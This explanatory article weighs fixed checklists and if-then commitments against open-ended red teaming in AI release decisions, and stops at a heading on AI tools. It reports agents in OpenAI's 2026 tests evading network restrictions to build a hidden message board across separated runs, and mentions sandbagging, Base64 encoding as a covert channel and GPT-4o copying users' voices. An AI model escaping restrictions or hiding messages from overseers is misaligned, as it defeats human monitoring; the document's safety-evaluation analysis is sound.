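# Fixed checklists versus open-ended adversarial analysis in AI release decisions

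## What a release decision is and what evidence goes into it

A release decision is an AI developer's choice to deploy a model, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. To judge whether the model is safe enough, the developer can use fixed criteria, which are questions, tests and pass marks written before anyone examines the model. It can also use open-ended adversarial analysis, in which skilled people or AI tools search, without a set list of questions, for ways the model could fail or help someone do harm. Large developers generally use both, and people in the field disagree about how much weight each deserves. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

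### Who decides, and what they can choose

The developer itself decides whether to release a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards and recommends a course of action. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The advisory group cannot delay the decision, because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

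People outside the company have much less power. At most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?*. Governments have begun to ask for early access to models. A US executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who join the scheme would give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order says it authorises no mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft points out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting system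 de facto licensing. State laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A developer makes more than one release decision about a model. It often uses its newest system inside the company first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes how little outsiders know about how companies make that earlier decision. OpenAI's procedure covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, significant AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) even when only its staff use them, and large changes to an older model's terms of use.

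A developer has several options between releasing a model and withholding it. It can delay the release. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive said the delay might be extended if the company was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The developer can also limit access to chosen customers or partners, or add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Finally, the developer can start with a small group of users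 and expand access while it watches for abuse.

Most of these options are available only while the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or shut the service down. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and alter them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible.

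### The evidence

Testing for misuse usually starts from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. The choice of threat determines which weaknesses the test can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains threat models with the example of a bank that hires a team to try to break into its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files instead of lockpicks, which would only arouse suspicion.

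AI developers differ widely in how precisely they describe the attackers they plan for. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, which develops coding models, describes one attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies mention only "terrorists" or a "low-skilled actor", and some describe no attacker.

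Standardised evaluations are tests with fixed tasks and scoring, so a tester can repeat them on any model and easily compare the results. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists, on practical laboratory knowledge in virology. Zhang reports that before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

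*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the scores measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift them, and a model may score low because the testers gave it less computing power or poorer tools than later users will have. OpenAI tries to correct for such low scores by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses and giving it the best tools available, but it still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

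Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker or a hostile user. The testers may be biologists, security specialists or other experts, and they often produce a judgement rather than a score. When experts worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, their overall impression was that it speeds up research but does not have truly new ideas. Such findings depend heavily on who the testers are and what they have to work with.

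An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a stand-in for it, with and without a model. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley in which one group of novices answered biosecurity questions with the help of several leading models, while a similar group had only ordinary internet search. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. This comes closer to measuring the difference the model makes, which is what matters for a release, though it still tests answers to questions rather than laboratory work. The result also varies with the choice of participants, the time allowed and the tasks.

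The last kind of evidence comes from trial use by the company's own staff or a limited number of customers. OpenAI counts the gradual widening of access, with monitoring for abuse, as evidence that its safeguards work. It also uses user reports and manual inspection of earlier deployments to look for unexpected bad behaviour. Trial use shows how the model behaves in real work, but many harms appear only later, when other firms have built the model into their products and large numbers of people use them.

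Some developers draw these materials together in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Fixed questions and fixed decision rules

Arguments about checklists often run two separate matters together. One is whether the developer settles in advance what it will ask of the model. The other is whether it settles in advance what it will do with the answers. A company can do either without the other, which gives four combinations:

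- Fixed questions with a fixed rule. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, compares its models on public benchmarks with outside models. If a G42 model scores lower than one that evaluators have already found to be definitely below a capability threshold (the level of ability at which stated safeguards become necessary), the company presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rule.
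- Fixed questions with a discretionary decision. OpenAI runs a set battery of automated tests with performance levels chosen beforehand. Those levels are only indicative. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whether a model has reached a threshold is in the end a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests themselves were.
- Free search with a fixed rule. Suppose a company lets its red team look for anything at all, and promises beforehand to hold the release if any tester reports a way to cause serious harm. The search has no script, but the consequence of a finding does. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in rocketry, where the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch.
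- Free search with a discretionary decision. Here the red team looks for anything, and executives weigh what it found against everything else they know. The "deep dives" that OpenAI's advisory group can order come near to this. They may include expert red teaming, outside laboratory studies or any other activity the group requests, though they serve to check capabilities already on the company's list.

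A method called red teaming may be a fixed checklist or an open-ended analysis. CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming and found that some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a ready-made set of prompts built around one fixed threat model. Others, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, leave testers to supply their own questions. A company that runs only Garak may fairly say it has done red teaming, even though it has asked only fixed questions.

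Decision rules vary as well. Many are if-then commitments, which promise that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before the company proceeds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* distinguishes companies that will withhold a model or stop development once it crosses a threshold from companies that use a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger protection. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counted nine company policies with capability thresholds and found that two, those of xAI and Magic, rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most.

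An objection to one of these choices may not apply to the other. For example, the objection that a test battery is too narrow is not by itself a reason to replace binding rules with executive discretion.

### Two errors and three kinds of risk

A developer can mistakenly release a model that goes on to do serious harm, or hold back one that would have done none. If it holds back a harmless model, people lose whatever the model would have contributed to medicine, research or ordinary work in the meantime, and the developer loses sales. With the same evidence, a stricter standard for release blocks more harmful models but also more harmless ones. Better evidence can make both mistakes less likely. Restrictions and added safeguards make either mistake less serious, because a restricted model has fewer chances to do harm and still does some good.

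When the evidence is unclear, a developer has to choose which mistake to risk. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A developer with that policy accepts some unnecessary safeguards so that there are fewer dangerous releases. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave the public unprotected if they wait.

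Whether a release counts as harmful also depends on the developer's threshold for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

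Three kinds of risk matter here, and they differ in how well a developer's tests cover them. The first kind is listed and tested, and the standard example is help for novices who want to make a known biological weapon. Many company policies include this risk, and developers have question sets, expert red teams and uplift trials for it.

Other risks are listed but badly tested. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it can measure that capability and other conditions are met. Some capabilities that don't qualify go into a separate category for research, including sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's criteria. A year later, harmful manipulation appeared in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which calls the approach to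 it "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing before release.

The remaining risks are not listed, either because nobody thought of them or because nobody thought they were worth including. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes systematically identifying unprecedented events as an unsolved problem, since records of past incidents are a poor guide to them. It can also be unclear whether a risk is already listed. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and set up a message board across runs that were supposed to stay separate. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's list included "loss of control" by the end of May, but whether that entry covers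 such a message board depends on how broadly one reads it.

A fixed checklist contains no question about a risk that its writers never considered, although a test written for another purpose may happen to expose it. An open-ended search might find such a risk or miss it. The dispute between the two approaches is mostly about how often each finds these unlisted risks, and how much a developer can conclude when neither has found any.

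## The case for criteria fixed in advance

Supporters of fixed criteria generally accept that no list of risks is complete, but they worry more about what happens when a company has a finished model, a launch date and unclear test results. With no rule to follow, its managers can talk themselves into releasing the model. That is harder if the company has already published what it will test and what it must do if the results are bad, and outsiders can then check whether it kept its word. If-then commitments are the best-known version of this idea in AI.

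### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He joined Anthropic in 2025. The paper's main example is a five-part one about advice on weapons.

- The threat model. A language model takes the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work would give that expertise to anyone with access.
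- The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.
- A test that shows whether a model is near the threshold.
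- The required safeguards. Even a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights.
- The duty to delay. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards does not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky expects that this would usually mean pausing development once warning signs appear.

Real policies do not always have all five. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had thresholds and a range of possible safeguards, but the company would choose among the safeguards case by case. When METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

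### From a test result to a decision

The test is hard to design. The most informative experiment would be an uplift trial in which determined novices with basic equipment tried to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Researchers could ask volunteers to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise volunteers by chat, and then use the transcripts to write automated questions. When he wrote, testers most often just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

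Suppose a developer starts with the simple questions and the model does worse than people working without an advanced model. These questions are much easier than guiding someone through the production of a weapon, so the developer can argue that the model would make a poor adviser. The model is not near the threshold, so the commitment requires nothing more and this risk gives no reason to delay the release.

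A high score is harder to interpret, because a model that answers easy questions may still fail at the real task, or may have memorised similar questions in training. The developer can pay for a more realistic test, such as the laboratory trial. It can also leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when the model seems close to the threshold, so that it doesn't have to prove the model has crossed it.

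From then on, the decision depends on the safeguards. A red team tries to get weapons advice out of the model, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails. If someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets around its training to refuse), the developer has to hold the model back, repair the safeguards and test again. If the filters work but thieves could easily copy the weights, the developer has to secure the weights before proceeding. There is also a case against publishing the weights at this level, but Karnofsky leaves that question open because open models also bring large benefits.

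Even a strict if-then commitment therefore relies on adversarial testing at this stage. The developer has fixed in advance which harm the red team must try to cause and what happens if the team succeeds, but has not asked the team to look for other harms.

### The reasoning of 2023

Companies began to publish such commitments, called responsible scaling policies, in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things a good policy should cover: limits (the observations that would indicate it is unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, a planned response and accountability.

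METR's main argument was that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a conditional promise. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the promise to require strong safeguards soon, while a sceptic will expect it to require little more than some testing. Neither has to persuade the other first, as long as the tests are accurate enough to show who was right. METR also hoped that voluntary policies would give governments tested practices to build on. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, by another early supporter, added that commitments help a laboratory plan ahead and help outsiders predict what it will do.

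Lawmakers have since adopted part of the idea. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

METR saw from the start that the approach depended on tests that reliably gave early warning without constant false alarms, and it was not sure that anyone could build them.

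### Pressure at the time of release

Just before release, a developer usually knows the most about a model, but it has also spent heavily on it and may have customers waiting. People who write a rule a year earlier do not know which product it will delay, so they have less reason to bend it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people want rigid policies because they expect companies to do the wrong thing when it matters and think vague wording makes that easier. He calls the worry fair as far as it goes.

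The protection is only partial, because a company that writes a rule can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. In 2023, METR asked for safeguards against rushed or secretive policy changes. It also suggested an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals were advancing quickly. To use it, the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was no longer scaling safely.

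Commercial pressure can also shift from the release decision to the measurement of a model's capabilities. Karnofsky recalls enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities that would have required a pause, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. If crossing a threshold would cost a company a great deal, there is a strong reason to have someone else do the measuring, or at least check it.

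### Outside checks and comparisons

An outsider can show that a company broke its rule only if the rule is public and specific. They would struggle to show that it broke a promise to use good judgement. Karnofsky expects if-then commitments to succeed in the long run only if qualified outside auditors emerge and governments back the commitments with regulation.

Auditors also need to see the results. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute published test results for five language models without naming the models. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gave this as an example of how little the public could learn from outside testing. It also cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers and testers had used on leading models by March 2024. A company could choose its own tests, and readers could not compare its results with a competitor's.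 In response, Kaiyom and colleagues ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

Such comparisons are now much more common. The security company Gray Swan has run the same test of safeguards against chemical misuse on 54 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attacker's chance of breaking the safeguards in a single attempt was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026.

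The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use, so a company that falls short of it cannot easily call it impractical.

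### What a standard benchmark covers

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one current benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on 1 December. It combines five tests, one of which uses common tricks for getting around refusals. The testers send each model harmful and harmless requests of the same type, and record how often it refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. If they counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would score highest. The final score averages both rates but gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. The testers run open-weight models without separate safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same.

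The firm and its partners listed five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The first version of the index scores only a few harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, hacking, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. It also leaves deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and malicious tool calls (in which an AI agent uses other software to do harm) for a later version. The score therefore mostly measures how a model responds to dangerous requests, and covers very little of what it might do wrong when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

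AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, covers twelve kinds of hazard and grades systems from Poor to Excellent. Its developers keep some of the prompts secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. The first version tests only one request and one reply at a time, so it misses harms that develop over a long conversation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) warn in *AILuminate* that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

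Adding more benchmarks helps less than one might expect. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight benchmarks across 192 models and noted that benchmarks often duplicate one another, which makes combined scores hard to interpret.

### Lists of known steps

Hospitals have tested checklists on a scale that AI companies have not. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) reports on eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania, that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed, for example, that they had the right patient, had given antibiotics within the past hour and had counted the needles and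 sponges.

The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. All the hospitals already had antibiotics, but staff often gave them at the wrong time. With the checklist, the share of patients who received them properly rose from 56% to 83%.

The study had no control group, so the improvement may not all be due to the checklist. Staff who know they are being studied may also work more carefully, although the results were much the same whether or not an observer was in the room. Besides boxes to tick, the checklist included prompts for the surgeon to talk through critical or unexpected steps and for the anaesthetist to raise concerns about the particular patient. Some of the benefit may have come from those conversations.

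A larger study had a less encouraging result. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures in the months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with 106,370 procedures afterwards. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. For deaths, the data were consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise.

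Urbach and colleagues considered whether the checklist works less well than the earlier studies suggested or whether hospitals had not used it properly. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the province had not required any team training. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that the Harvard physician Lucian Leape, in an editorial published with the study, doubted that compliance was so complete. At one Dutch hospital that made the list compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

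This is reasonable evidence for writing down steps that people already know to be useful but sometimes skip. An AI developer might list a test of the model with its refusals removed. The Ontario results suggest that a company can report completing every step and still gain little from the list. Neither study measured whether a checklist helps a team notice a danger that is not on it.

### Fixed rules for weighing evidence

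Psychologists have long compared fixed decision rules (mechanical prediction) with expert judgement (clinical prediction). *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing the two on questions of human health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. The experts' experience made little difference to these results.

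A committee that decides on a release faces a similar task. It has to combine test scores, expert opinions and results from trial use, and it may weigh the same evidence differently from one launch to the next. A fixed rule would at least be consistent. But many of the rules in these studies came from large numbers of past cases with known outcomes. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they have to choose their pass marks by argument. The studies also compared ways of using evidence already gathered, and did not test whether a rule or an expert is better at noticing that important evidence is missing.

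### A target for a whole company

The best evidence for fixed criteria within AI comes from Anthropic. Its policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models above a certain capability. The third, ASL-3, required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse, chiefly by people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says this standard pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the costs reasonable.

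Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy required that resistance. Engineers also had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers.

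Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. The published goal gave them a shared answer, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer kept track of decisions that might undermine it. Anthropic also published a report on how the safeguards met the standard. When staff later proposed loosening something, colleagues pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

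This is an insider's account, and nobody can test what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Karnofsky helped devise the approach, which gives him a reason to see it as a success. But he also led the effort to replace this version of the policy, and he is frank about where it failed. Some other companies have introduced similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic counts this as part of its policy's influence, though those companies might have done so anyway as models became more capable.

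The same policy had mixed effects elsewhere. It made people work hard on the goals it named, which helped only when those were the right goals. Staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by skilled employees, and Karnofsky fears that the focus on protecting the model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work. He is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics was worth all the effort it received. The safeguards that people expected at the next level looked so far out of reach that they created little urgency, and he concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

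### Risks outside the list

In the Carnegie paper, Karnofsky admits this weakness, writing that the most important risks may be ones that get little attention today, including some that nobody has thought of. He argues that a commitment can still help against unforeseen dangers, because different threats often call for the same safeguards.

METR's examples from 2023 were a model that helps people make biological weapons and a model that can copy itself and gather resources without human help. Either would need strong security around its weights, so a developer that prepared only for the first would already have done much of the work for the second.

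How far this helps depends on how the unforeseen harm arises. Secure weights protect against many kinds of misuse by thieves, including kinds nobody has imagined, but they do little about harm from a model the company itself is running. For example, neither secure weights nor a filter for questions about weapons would have stopped OpenAI's agents from setting up their message board in 2026. Karnofsky also excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, which he thinks companies and governments may handle best by watching for them and reacting.

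## The case for open-ended adversarial analysis

Supporters of open-ended analysis start from Karnofsky's concession that a list contains only the dangers its writers foresaw. Standard benchmarks have the same limit. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, points out that benchmarks measure existing notions of harm. When a model gains a new ability, people may not yet understand what harm it could do, let alone have written a test for it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer of a new kind of system may have no reliable benchmark and too little experience to know what a good one would measure.

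Attackers also are not limited to a developer's list. They need to find only one weakness, while the developer has to find and fix all of them. If the developer tests only for the attacks it expects, attackers and ordinary users will discover the rest after release. Supporters of open-ended analysis would rather have friendly experts look first and investigate anything that seems odd.

A model's risks also depend on how people use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using a language model to help with creative writing with using the same model to summarise patient records. The second use is clearly more dangerous, but the model's benchmark scores are the same in both, so someone has to look at the particular product and ask what could go wrong.

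### The flaw hypothesis method

Open-ended adversarial analysis is older than AI red teaming. In the early 1970s, specialists could test whether a computer's security controls worked as specified, but no specification lists a system's flaws. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, explains the flaw hypothesis method, which he first published in 1973. Testers study the system, form hypotheses about where it might be weak and check each one.

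- Generation. The team reads the design documents and holds brainstorming sessions on how to attack the system. It writes up each suspected flaw on a separate sheet.
- Confirmation. The team ranks its suspicions by how likely and how serious they are. It checks most of them on paper and tries some on the live system.
- Generalisation. For each real flaw, the team asks why it exists and whether the same cause has produced others. In one IBM operating system, testers traced a simple coding error to a piece of shared code that had spread it to several places.
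- Elimination. The team recommends repairs, or outside controls for flaws that are impractical to repair.

An open-ended search can guide testers on where to look without specifying what they will find. Weissman lists the ten most productive sources of ideas about possible flaws, beginning with past flaws in similar systems. Others include unclear designs, unstated assumptions and the connections between parts of a system, which often have flaws because nobody was responsible for designing them.

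Weissman recommends that a penetration test use a team of about four people for no more than six months, because productivity falls after that. In one early study, testers confirmed about one flaw per person per hour and stopped only because they had no more time. Most penetration tests end when the budget runs out, so the end of a test doesn't show that the testers have found every flaw.

UC Davis (2025) still teaches the method. Students learn that a study's value lies in its documentation and conclusions, such as whether the flaws are endemic, and does not depend on whether the break-in succeeded.

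### How a red-team exercise works

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company plans and runs these exercises. One of the largest, in 2024, tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation.

OpenAI's staff first decide which areas matter most, based on early test results, past problems and the ways people are likely to use the model. They write some opening questions for each area, then choose testers to suit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. It also considers testers' ages, languages and home countries. More than 100 outsiders tested GPT-4o between March and June 2024. They spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29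 countries, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and findings.

The next choice is which version of the model to test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do on its own and gives testers the most room to find unexpected behavior. But an early version is harder to use, and later training may make the findings obsolete. Testing a nearly finished version shows which risks the safeguards fail to remove. Only testing the released product shows exactly what users get, but by then they already have it. OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o. Ten people tried early versions in single exchanges, 30 then tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. In the final phase, the testers talked to the model in real time through an iPhone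 app.

Testers' instructions describe the model, its known limits and how to report a finding. In a structured exercise, they may also list the harms to look for and the people who might cause them. In an exploratory exercise, the instructions are often open-ended, and testers try whatever they like. The GPT-4o exercise had elements of both. OpenAI asked testers to discover capabilities, assess new risks and stress-test the safeguards, and their work covered many categories, including bias, private information and impersonation.

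What testers find during open-ended exploration depends partly on their tools. API access lets them run many prompts automatically, while the ordinary consumer app encourages them to behave more like real users. OpenAI has also built interfaces that show several answers side by side so testers can compare them quickly.

Testers record the exchange, the kind of risk, how serious they think it is (low, medium or high, for example) and why. OpenAI then decides whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if so, whether the behaviour breaks it. If no policy covers it, the company has to decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave, so a risk that nobody had listed can be added at this stage.

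Finally, staff turn some findings into repeatable tests. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed gaps in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI started with the testers' prompts and had GPT-4 write more like them. An automated classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request before it reached the image generator. The original exploration took a lot of skilled work, but OpenAI can run the resulting test on later versions with little effort.

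This procedure does not oblige a developer to act on what the testers report. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming also needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks it reveals.

### From an asset to a question

A threat model gives testers somewhere to start, because with complete freedom they could spend months on trivial faults. Microsoft's red team begins with a possible harm and works backwards to how it could happen. OpenAI's staff ask what is at risk, for whom, and from whom or what.

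Suppose a public library plans to add an AI assistant to its website. Members log in, and the assistant recommends books based on what they have borrowed.

- The asset is the privacy of members' borrowing records.
- The actor is a member's teenage daughter, who has no technical skill and means no harm.
- The path runs through the family computer, where her father is still logged in. She asks for something good to read, and the assistant explains its suggestion by mentioning the books on divorce that he borrowed last month.
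- The question for the testers is whether someone other than the cardholder can learn what the cardholder has borrowed in the course of an ordinary conversation.

The library can use this question to design the exercise. Testers need the whole website, with invented borrowing records, because the language model alone has no records to reveal. The testers should include librarians and teenagers. A standard privacy test might measure how often the assistant refuses to give out a named person's address. That test would miss this problem because the daughter never asks for anything private.

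The testers can also look into problems outside the original question. While chatting about books, a tester may notice that the library's assistant cancels other members' reservations whenever somebody says a request is urgent. The tester can investigate this at once, even though nobody at the library had thought of it.

### What free exploration has found

Ahmad and colleagues' main example of a newly discovered risk is GPT-4o's unintended imitation of users' voices. In rare cases during testing, the model replied in a voice that resembled the user's.

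It is debatable whether this risk was unlisted. OpenAI had already identified the danger of impersonation with Voice Engine, its earlier system for generating voices, and impersonation was one of the categories that the GPT-4o testers covered. But the known danger came from users who wanted to copy somebody's voice, and here the model copied one without being asked. The discovery was therefore a new way for a listed harm to arise. It is also not entirely clear who discovered it. In the system card, OpenAI says only that it happened "during testing", while Ahmad and colleagues, writing three months later, credit the red team.

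Even so, a fixed test that counted refusals could easily have missed the problem, because nobody had asked for an imitation. OpenAI also generally scored only the words of the model's spoken replies, and a transcript doesn't show a change of voice.

OpenAI responded by training the model to use a few approved voices. It also added a separate classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In its internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The underlying fault remained in the model. OpenAI also warned that the classifier might cut off some harmless conversations in languages other than English.

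OpenAI's formal capability thresholds cover a much narrower range of risks than its red teaming. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, its Safety Advisory Group checked them against thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that copied its users' voices could have stayed below all three.

An earlier discovery seems closer to a complete surprise. Red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. This ability is harmless in itself, but two models might use a similar one to exchange messages that people cannot easily read. OpenAI then developed tests of whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

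By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, often testing much more than the model. In a video-processing application, it found an outdated piece of ordinary software that might have let an outsider reach internal systems. Microsoft updated the software and isolated it from the network. No safety benchmark for language models would have revealed the flaw, but a conventional security checklist might have, because flaws of that type were well known.

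In another operation, the team suspected that the latest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots. It connected one to software that recognises and produces speech, and built a working prototype of an automated scammer that could talk with its victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that such investigations help the team define new categories of harm and write tests for them. A developer that took its checklist from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which no longer covered persuasion, would have had no particular reason to test for this ability.

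In some operations, Microsoft's testers have acted as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see whether a chatbot's replies could make matters worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone extracts it deliberately. When the testers play attackers, they find that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

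The authors do not expect this work ever to be complete. They recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, to make attacks steadily more expensive. All these accounts come from the developers themselves, who choose which discoveries to publish, so nobody can tell from them how often exploration misses something.

### AI tools that do part of the exploring

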